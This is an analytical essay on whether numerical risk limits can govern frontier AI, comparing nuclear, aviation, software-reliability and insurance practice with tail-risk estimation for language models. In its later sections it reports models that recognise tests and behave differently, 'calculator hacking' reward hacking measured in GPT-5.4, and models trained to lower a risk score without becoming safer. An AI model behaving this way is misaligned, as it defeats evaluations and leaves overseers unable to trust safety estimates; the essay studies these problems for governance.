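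The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory duties, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. According to the NRC's press release, someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being fatally injured in a reactor accident.

Critics in Congress thought the NRC had made the results look more certain than they were, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method but couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the margins of error, partly because data were scarce and partly because the team couldn't quantify common-cause failures. In a policy statement of January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer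 considered the overall risk estimate reliable, but it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment.

About ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The instruments indicated that it was closed, the reactor lost coolant, and part of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors mattered more than people thought.

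### Accuracy and usefulness

The study's reputation recovered after the accident, but that doesn't mean its probabilities were right. But Robert Budnitz, a member of Lewis's review group, judged 40 years later that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) used the operating record to argue that the study had not underestimated the probability of a core melt.

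That record was too short to test the estimate well. Rasmussen's team put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, so a fleet of 100 reactors would have one about every 200 years, and a few decades without one would tell us little. The accident at Three Mile Island happened after only a few hundred reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. A single accident is weak evidence, but if anything it suggests that the estimate was too low. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has also criticised nuclear risk assessments for assuming that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

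The finding about small leaks didn't depend on the overall figure, because they would have kept the same place in the ranking even if every probability in the study had been ten times too low. But an error of that size could make a risk above a fixed limit appear to be below it. The precedent is therefore good evidence for making estimates and much weaker evidence for judging safety by whether they meet a limit. Making the estimate was also not enough to prevent the accident, which happened more than three years after the study came out.

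A supporter of targets can reply that estimates become more accurate once people use them, because an estimate has to exist before anyone can correct it. The Lewis review found that the risk estimate it examined treated earthquakes, fires and human error poorly, and the NRC then funded research on all three.

Numerical goals came into use gradually. During the dispute over reactor shutdown, AEC staff had set an informal goal of 10⁻⁶ for a major accident and a tenth of that for any single type of accident. Wellock points out that nobody could verify such goals without generations of operating experience. In 1986 the NRC adopted formal safety goals. Under one of them, a reactor accident should add no more than a thousandth to the risk of sudden accidental death that people near a plant already face. In 1995 the NRC endorsed the use of probabilistic assessment throughout its work, and in 1998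 it issued a guide to using risk estimates in decisions about changes to a plant's licence.

Behrens and Özcan give the American limits as 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage and 10⁻⁶ for a large radioactive release. The NRC uses these figures more as benchmarks, alongside its engineering rules, than as the requirements Behrens and Özcan describe. British nuclear regulators rely less on numerical thresholds and ask operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Nuclear practice is thus closer to what Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI, where risk estimates would inform decisions but not determine them.

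### Scrutiny, comparison and correction

Another argument for numerical targets, which doesn't depend on the nuclear record, is that critics can check and correct a number published with its working. The errors in the rail guide's brake example are easy to find because the guide lists the component rates. If its analysts had written only that the risk was low, nobody could have checked that claim.

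However, Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust figures that look precise. Publishing the working doesn't always help. Lewis's group found the *Reactor Safety Study* so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning, and some of their good criticisms went unanswered. The proposal therefore includes auditors, who could insist on a model they can trace. Gabriel Weil argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. Touzet and colleagues leave open who should do the auditing.

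Another argument is that numbers allow comparison. A regulator could see whether a model adds more risk through cyberattacks or through biological weapons, and which company's model is riskier. A developer could see which step of a scenario AI makes much easier, and put its safeguards there. But two companies using different methods may get different answers for the same model. Aviation, banking and nuclear power deal with this through international standards, and AI would need similar standards.

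If companies used a common method, some errors would cancel when their estimates were compared. For example, if every company assumed ten times too many attackers, all their estimates would be ten times too high, but their order would stay the same. Errors cancel only when the estimates share them, so few would cancel in a comparison between cyber and biological risk, whose estimates depend on different assumptions. Cancellation also wouldn't help a regulator who wanted to know whether any company was below the limit.

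Supporters also value numbers because evidence can show them to be wrong. If a developer predicts 50 successful attacks a year and investigators count 500, the developer has to explain the difference, whereas "moderate risk" could fit either count. Wellock's point about unverifiable goals still applies to rare catastrophes, since nobody can wait to see whether one happens only once in a million years. Analysts can instead test the parts of an estimate, as a train operator does by counting relay failures. Researchers can measure how often novices complete one step of an attack with a model's help, and incident reports can show whether attempts are increasing. SaferAI, where most of Touzet's co-authors work, has since built cyberattack models with a six-step method that breaks the estimate into parts like these. But testing the parts won't reveal a scenario that the analysts left out.

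Perhaps the best argument for a risk limit, as opposed to an estimate, is that a company that has spent a billion dollars training a model will want to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the company sets its own limit, or can revise it after seeing the test results, it will probably reach that conclusion. It can't choose or revise a limit that a regulator fixed in advance.

The company could still adjust the estimate. If an analyst multiplies five uncertain probabilities, halving each one lowers the result by a factor of 32. The reactor manufacturers had an interest in low probabilities and produced very low ones. The AEC wasn't neutral either, because it wanted to reassure the public. A regulator could make it harder to understate the risk by prescribing some inputs, such as the number of attackers, and by having auditors replace doubtful values and recalculate. However,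 auditors can't correct a value confidently when the evidence fits a wide range.

### Guarantees alongside probabilities

Touzet and colleagues don't want regulators to rely on probabilities alone. They surveyed five industries and concluded that each combines probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements, each of which a system must meet however unlikely the event it guards against.

| Industry | Use of probabilities | Deterministic element |
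|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Frequency of core damage and radioactive release | The plant must withstand listed accidents, such as a major coolant pipe break |
| Aviation | Likelihood and severity of each hazard | The aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
| Finance | Likely size of losses | Banks face tests against a prescribed recession or market fall |
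| Cybersecurity | Expected loss in money | Analysts score the severity of known weaknesses, mostly ignoring how likely an attack is |
| US Navy submarines | Selective, mainly for new technology such as lithium-ion batteries | Engineers must supply verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding |

The cybersecurity entry is weak support for the conclusion, since a severity score does not guarantee safety. The submarine programme is closer to a counterexample, because it excludes probabilistic assessments from certification on the grounds that nobody can verify them. A critic of AI risk estimates could cite that rule. Touzet and colleagues can answer that submarine engineers can test steel and inspect welds instead, whereas no comparable test would show that an AI model will never help to cause a catastrophe.

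They argue that the probability of some AI harms must be zero, and that developers should have to provide deterministic proof. No industry in the survey literally achieves zero. A nuclear designer proves that a plant survives a list of accidents, but the list may be incomplete. Nobody can yet write a stable list for AI, because a general-purpose model has too many uses, may gain unexpected abilities, and can find ways around a rule. Its developers also didn't design its internal workings piece by piece, so they can't examine each piece separately.

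Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI with provably safe components and into methods for understanding how existing models work internally. Until that research succeeds, regulators who adopted their scheme would have risk estimates without the guarantees that support them in other industries, which would make errors in the estimates more serious.

### Pricing imagined catastrophes

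A regulator might want estimates from someone other than the developer, such as insurers, who routinely estimate losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government ask insurers to estimate the losses from hypothetical AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorist attacks. Each year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and insurers calculate the losses. This terrorism exercise is compulsory for all but the smallest firms.

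In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026) puts the insured losses at $14.6 billion.

This gives the size of a loss but not its likelihood. In the simplest insurance model,

expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event.

In the Treasury's exercise, one modelled loss from an attack on nuclear plants exceeded $240 billion. If such an attack happens once in 1,000 years, the expected loss is more than $240 million a year. If it happens once in 100,000 years, the expected loss is more than $2.4 million a year. The exercise doesn't establish which frequency is right, and a regulator needs both the probability and the size of the loss to compare the risk with a limit.

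Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, had already suggested a fuller version in which insurers also assign probabilities. They would keep the insurers separate from the people who write the scenarios, presumably so that writing a vivid scenario doesn't lead someone to overestimate its probability. Repeating the exercise would gradually add events that nobody had imagined before. They concede that nobody can list every harm from frontier AI, so even perfect estimates for the listed scenarios would leave out some of the risk.

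Insurers may also know too little to help. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, points to the lack of data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. Carpenter and colleagues reply that many people considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001, and that insurers now cover it throughout the United States. They add that an AI-assisted cyberattack would do kinds of damage that insurers already know how to price, and that the government's terrorism insurance programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

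The comparison with terrorism is less reassuring than it sounds, because the insurance market relies on a federal programme that promises to pay most of the largest losses. Hemenway (2026) reported in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* that the programme had still not been reauthorised in September 2026. It has also never paid a claim, so no payout has tested the insurers' estimates.

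An insurer loses nothing directly if it misjudges a hypothetical scenario. Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. This should make insurers more careful, but they have less reason to be accurate about harms far larger than their capital, because they can't lose more than that. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the AI developer Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

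## The case that very small AI risks cannot be estimated credibly

Critics of numerical targets doubt that anyone can credibly estimate AI risks as small as a strict target would require. Engineers made the core of this argument in the early 1990s about software in aircraft and nuclear plants, starting from how little a test without failures can prove.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which is about 5% when λ × T = 3. A system with that failure rate would very probably have failed during the test. After T hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about

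3 ÷ T failures per hour.

Showing that a failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻³ per hour takes 1,000 failure-free hours, but showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years, and a single failure would lengthen the test by more than half.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA applied similar arithmetic to flight control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement of no more than a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. At that rate, one copy of the software would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

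Developers normally fix faults as tests reveal them, so they could try to predict a program's final reliability from its rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. One of them failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But the 23rd fault would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

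Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

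The strict target isn't excessive, though a weaker one would be easier to test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Aviation regulators kept the figure but excluded software faults from it, as rail standards do.

### Redundant software

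Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by duplicating it, as with the chain of components in the brake example. Separate teams each write a version of the program, and the system uses the output most versions agree on.

Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions of a program, each of which fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If all three always fail on the same inputs, the rate is 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour, more than 300,000 times higher. Each version fails equally often in both cases, so testing the versions separately can't show which case is true.

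In the best-known experiment on this question, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of inputs are hard, and that every version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, so two independent versions would fail together on one in a million. The actual figure is

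1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,

which is a hundred times higher, even though neither team copied the other. A developer who uses one AI model to check another's answers may face the same problem, because models trained on similar data may find the same inputs hard.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that running several versions of a program is still somewhat more reliable than running one, but the gain is hard to measure. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A century-long test would have a better than 90% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from it that the versions fail independently would then calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

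### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that prior belief with the test results. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, the probability that a system survives another t hours, after T hours without a failure, is

((b + T) ÷ (b + T + t))ᵃ,

where a and b describe the prior belief. For an observer who starts with no information, this becomes T ÷ (T + t). A system that has run for T hours without failing then has even odds of running for another T. To expect even odds of surviving a billion hours, this observer needs to see a billion failure-free hours first.

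A strong prior belief shortens the test, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that belief. Before any test, an engineer whose prior has a = 1 and b = one million hours gives the system even odds of lasting a million hours. After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the engineer gives it even odds of lasting another 1,001,000 hours.

The belief therefore needs its own evidence. A company might point out that its development process has always produced good software. If a process has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product misses the 10⁻⁹ target. Even this estimate assumes that someone knows the first ten products met the target, and that the new one is similar to them.

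In conservative Bayesian methods, the engineer states only the defensible part of the prior belief, such as Bishop's probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and assumes the worst about everything else. If that probability is 90% and the software runs for T hours without a failure, the chance that it fails in the next T hours is at most 2.6%, whatever its failure rate would be if it did contain faults. The chance was 50% for the observer with no prior information.

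Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier argument and gave more weight to this probability of perfection. They also said that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, and denied having set a fixed one. Faster computers now allow much longer simulated tests, but engineers then have to ask whether they can trust the simulation and the program that checks the results. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

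These methods suit a small program with one job, such as shutting down a reactor. They are much less useful for a language model, because nobody could defend the belief that it never gives a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely words. When the researchers sampled 10,000 varied answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

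### Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of human extinction from AI have even less basis for their estimates than software engineers, who at least know what a failure would look like. They worry that governments may restrict people's freedom on the basis of a probability that nobody can justify, though they don't object to such forecasts in principle or to companies using them privately. They see only three ways to justify a probability: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and a forecaster's subjective judgement.

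Insurers estimate a driver's risk by induction from the crashes of similar drivers, and a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. Extinction by AI has no such group. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can't infer from either how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The objection seems right about extinction, but it is weaker for harms that resemble ones that already happen. Criminals already commit fraud and break into computer networks, so an analyst can start from records of those crimes and adjust for the effect of AI. The adjustment may still be badly wrong, especially if AI brings in new kinds of attacker.

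Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroid impacts as an example of a risk that can be estimated adequately by deduction. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and can extend the relationship between size and frequency to impacts that nobody has seen. They can then use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI has no comparable theory, since the unknowns concern technical progress and how people will govern it.

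The brake's fault tree is also a deduction, and the scenarios that Touzet and colleagues propose for AI have a similar structure. Analysts can fill in more of a scenario with measurements for some harms than for others. For example, researchers can measure how many people click on a phishing email written by AI, but not how often a superintelligent system would escape human control.

The remaining method is expert judgement, and expert forecasts of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 100 or more. Track records cannot show which of these forecasters to trust, because a habit of overstating tiny risks is undetectable in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and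 around a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the higher score.

They suspect that forecasters overstate the risk, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers. They set underestimates aside because, they argue, people who want restrictions have the burden of proof. But underestimates can also go unnoticed in a normal track record. If a forecaster says "one in a billion" whenever the true chance is one in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the events in the first 1,000 such forecasts will happen and expose the error.

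Underestimates matter more under a risk limit, because a developer would use a low figure to get permission to release a model. An estimate too unreliable to justify banning a model is also too unreliable to certify it as safe. The argument therefore weakens the case for a numerical limit as much as the case for the restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

The argument doesn't apply to every forecast about AI, however. Its proponents accept forecasts of AI milestones, and think forecasts of economic and social effects could be even more useful, because such events are common enough to identify good forecasters. The same reasoning should apply to harms that happen often.

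### The Waymo record

The risk from driverless taxis can be estimated by counting crashes. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Waymo's cars had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. Waymo puts the reduction at 47 crashes, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 50, a difference too large to be due to chance.

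The company publishes these figures itself, but IIHS, an American institute funded by car insurers, has also examined its record. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

Conclusions about deaths are harder to draw. American drivers average roughly one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, about two deaths would be expected in 220 million miles, with an 11% chance of none. Even zero deaths over that distance would therefore not show, with 95% confidence, that the cars kill fewer people per mile than average drivers do. By the zero-failure bound, showing that would take 300 million miles without a death, and showing a death rate one-tenth of the human average would take three billion.

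The fall in serious crashes is indirect evidence about deaths, since the two usually rise and fall together. But a computer may make different mistakes from a person, so a different proportion of its crashes could be fatal.

Even 220 million miles of driving is far too little to test the rail target. At an average of 20 miles per hour, it amounts to 11 million hours. If a type of failure never occurred in that time, its rate could still be as high as 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 270 times the 10⁻⁹ limit.

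The cars and their routes also change. In June 2026 Waymo said that it had expanded into more complex environments, including airports, since its previous analysis, and older miles are weaker evidence about these conditions. New cities also start with little data. Over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, typical human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injury, so a record of zero there would prove little.

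Experience with language models accumulates much faster, because people query them billions of times a day. Soon after release, a developer can count the common kinds of misbehaviour. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the release doesn't have that record yet, and a limit on catastrophic harm is supposed to prevent even the first catastrophe. The harm may also be hard to trace. A car crash leaves physical evidence, but someone may use a model's answer to commit a crime months later without the developer ever finding out.

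### Tests before release

The 3 ÷ T rule assumes that the test resembles real use and that the system stays the same. Neither is usually true of AI models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, explains that ordinary safety tests over-represent difficult and hostile prompts. Models can also sometimes tell that they are in a test and change their behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, even a billion good test answers are no evidence of how it behaves in use.

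To make the tests more realistic, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. The new models identified these replays as tests about as rarely as they mistook real conversations for tests. Predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

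The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model earned a reward in training without doing the task as intended. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and then found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real tools, which engineers may be able to fix. However, on average the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

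The four releases came between August 2025 and March 2026, so developers have little time to build up a record on one model before the next replaces it. Misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

Replays also can't detect very rare behaviour. The smallest rate that Williams and colleagues aimed to detect was about 0.003%, which is also the upper bound on the failure rate when 100,000 conversations contain no failures. A behaviour just below that rate could occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations. Replays are therefore useful for finding common faults, but the smallest rate they aimed to detect is far higher than one in a billion.

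### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Developers might not need to observe a rare failure if they could predict it from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this using elicitation probabilities. For example, a model may comply with a harmful request only once in 10,000 attempts. That 1-in-10,000 chance is the request's elicitation probability, and it measures how close the request comes to causing a failure, even if a tester who asks once sees only a refusal.

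The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, looked at the requests with the highest probabilities in a small test set and found a regular pattern. If p is the highest probability, then −ln p, the natural logarithm of p without its minus sign, shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. An invented example in which the factor is 0.8 shows how the forecast works:

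| Number of requests | −ln p | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | 2.1 | 12% |

A tester would measure the first two rows and calculate the others. The calculation magnifies small errors. If −ln p at 1,000 requests were 9 instead of 8, the forecast for a billion requests would be 0.8%, about 15 times lower.

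Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of harmful information. They used small samples to forecast the highest probability in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 72% were across all sample sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

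Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

These are good results for such a hard problem, but Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test data, and going from 1,000 test requests to a billion in use spans six. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, so they didn't examine what happens when users behave differently from testers.

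In a later test, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

They explain that this error is likely whenever the test set lacks a rare kind of input. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million gets past a model's safeguards. A test with a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred. If ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare ones, no statistical method can use them to predict the rare ones. Asteroid analysts can extrapolate with more confidence because large impacts follow the same physics as small ones.

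Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures follow the predicted line, rather than changing the method. On the toxic prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error to about a third. They have tried it only on models with up to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

Other researchers have reduced the number of samples needed to measure the probabilities themselves. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from this version and weight them to correct for the change. If the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. The results match those from ordinary sampling but require 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

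Angell and colleagues also found that the estimated probabilities depend heavily on wording. They had another AI model reword each harmful request in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the rewording with the largest effect raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³, a factor of 300 million. The first figure is far too small to check by ordinary sampling, so its exact value means little, but the estimates for many other requests also shifted by orders of magnitude. An estimate based on a single wording would fail the rail rule that minor changes in assumptions must not significantly change the requirements.

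Averaging over many wordings helps. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst case among 70% of their reworded requests from the other 30%. However, they split the rewordings at random, so the two groups would have contained different versions of the same requests. This is an easier test than predicting the worst case among requests on new subjects.

### The incentive to underestimate

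A company that must keep its risk below a limit benefits from a low estimate. Butler and Finelli saw this in software engineering, where strict reliability requirements created a "great incentive to create models" that would yield the required numbers. An unjustified assumption, such as that separately written programs fail independently, could then go unnoticed because it produced those numbers.

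Suppose that ten teams estimate the same risk, and that their errors are typically about tenfold in either direction. The lowest estimate will on average be about 35 times too low. A company that commissions all ten and submits only the lowest will appear much safer than it is, even if every team is honest.

AI tests allow many such choices. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models would produce extremely long answers to artificially generated prompts. The estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts. The researchers warn that the figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions and don't show how often the behaviour occurs in use. A company free to choose the prompts could pick the set that gives the lowest figure.

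It could also train the model to do well on the estimate. Schwarzer and Niekum trained a model to keep a password secret and to make its failures easier to forecast. When they left a safeguard out of the training, the forecast became more accurate, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They also warn that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

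If an estimate of a common harm is too low, the error would soon become clear. If Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers, for example, the company couldn't hide it for long. But a low estimate of the risk of a rare catastrophe could go uncorrected for decades, even if it was badly wrong.

People outside the companies also have an interest in how high the estimates are. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that in parts of the AI safety community, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to signal commitment. A regulator who distrusts developers' estimates therefore can't simply adopt their critics' figures.

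Abandoning numbers wouldn't remove the incentive either, since a company can write "low risk" as easily as 10⁻⁶. Littlewood and Strigini still favoured probabilities in 2011, after two decades of explaining that engineers could prove little with them. They regard it as a benefit of the method that a careful calculation sometimes shows there is little reason to be confident in a system before it enters service.

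## The case for using numbers as a guide and not as a pass mark

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubt that anyone can estimate small AI risks accurately but still want developers to try. They want companies to set risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, and to use them to choose capability thresholds. Until risk estimates improve, companies would base most of their decisions on the capability thresholds.

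In principle they would rather base decisions on risk, but a developer can measure a model's abilities much more reliably than it can estimate the harm those abilities will cause.

### From a tolerable risk to a test score

A company that followed this advice would start with the risk and work back to a test score. Suppose, with invented figures, that it will tolerate up to $20 million a year of extra damage from one kind of cyberattack. It then builds a risk model, which maps the path from the AI model's abilities to the harm. Criminals attempt the attack 100 times a year and each success costs $10 million, so the company can tolerate a rise of two percentage points in their success rate:

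100 × 0.02 × $10 million = $20 million per year.

Next the company looks for the level of ability that would cause such a rise. Suppose trials suggest that the success rate goes up by one percentage point for every ten points a model scores above 40 on a hacking test. A model would then reach the limit at a score of 60. The company sets its trigger at 50 to leave a margin, and any model that scores 50 or more needs extra safeguards before release.

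From then on the company only has to run the test. But the trigger still depends on the uncertain estimate. If criminals actually attempt the attack 400 times a year, a model that scores just under 50 adds nearly $40 million of damage, about twice the limit, and the company releases it without extra safeguards. The trigger should have been 45 or lower, and the test results would not reveal the mistake.

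Koessler and colleagues suggest using sensitivity analysis and data on near misses and small-scale harm to find the right capability level despite this uncertainty. They also think it can be useful to compare a new risk estimate directly with the limit, in case a capability threshold was wrong from the start or has gone out of date. In the example, a count of 400 attempts last year would be a reason for the company to lower its trigger.

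An estimate can also show that a trigger is too strict. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. An ability that sounds alarming may add little risk if attackers can't access the model or defences have improved.

### Informing and determining

A risk threshold determines a decision if a developer may not release a model whose estimated risk exceeds it, regardless of other considerations, and informs the decision if the developer weighs it alongside those considerations. For now, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds only to inform companies' decisions about releasing models and setting capability thresholds.

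An informing limit can still have consequences. Exceeding it might require the company to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. The company might also have to run deeper tests, perhaps with outside evaluators.

Some industries get a similar effect by using two limits. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ a year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. In between, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An estimate of 10⁻⁵ could be wrong by almost a factor of ten in either direction and the operator's duty would stay the same. This arrangement works much better with rough estimates than a single limit does, although some of the AI estimates that forecasters have tested were wrong by more than a factor of ten.

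Koessler and colleagues stop short of a strict rule mainly because they consider AI risk estimates unreliable. They note that there have been few past incidents and that the relevant knowledge is split between organisations. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weak points in society's defences.

A strict rule would also strengthen the incentive to underestimate risk. One remedy is to ask different assessors about different steps of a scenario. This presumably helps because someone who sees only one step can't easily manipulate the overall estimate.

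Critics of any such limit argue that general-purpose models, like electricity, have too many uses for their suppliers to foresee or take responsibility for them all. Koessler and colleagues consider this concern valid but not decisive. Courts already require more than causation before they hold someone liable, and a regulator could likewise specify which harms count. A limit makes most sense where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company, such as one that built a product on the model, could be held responsible instead.

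One reason to set a limit, even if it doesn't settle the decision, is that it ties a company's risk estimate to some action. Without a limit, the company can file the estimate away and forget it. A limit also leaves companies free to find their own ways of reducing risk, so regulators don't have to write today's safety measures into law while the technology is changing. But the regulator has to check every company's estimate, and may need to produce its own.

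Setting the limit means making hard moral choices, such as how to value a human life or the interests of future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model, and that regulators are the most legitimate people to make them.

Supporters of a fixed limit like that it stops a company from talking itself into accepting more risk once it has seen the results. The middle view gives up that protection. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimate suggests is too lax, if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. Good reasons to distrust an AI risk estimate are easy to find, and a company will look hardest for them when the estimate is unwelcome. A limit used as a guide therefore needs someone outside the company who sees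 the estimate and can object.

### What developers have adopted

Developers have mostly settled on capability thresholds. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agrees that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm. But it says that AI developers lack the failure data that let aviation regulators use risk thresholds, and it calls capability thresholds an effective compromise.

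The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds that developers typically use in sequence. The first, the "enabling capability threshold", identifies a model that could make extreme harm possible if released without further safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the developer adds safeguards and checks whether the safeguarded model meets a second, "acceptable training or deployment threshold".

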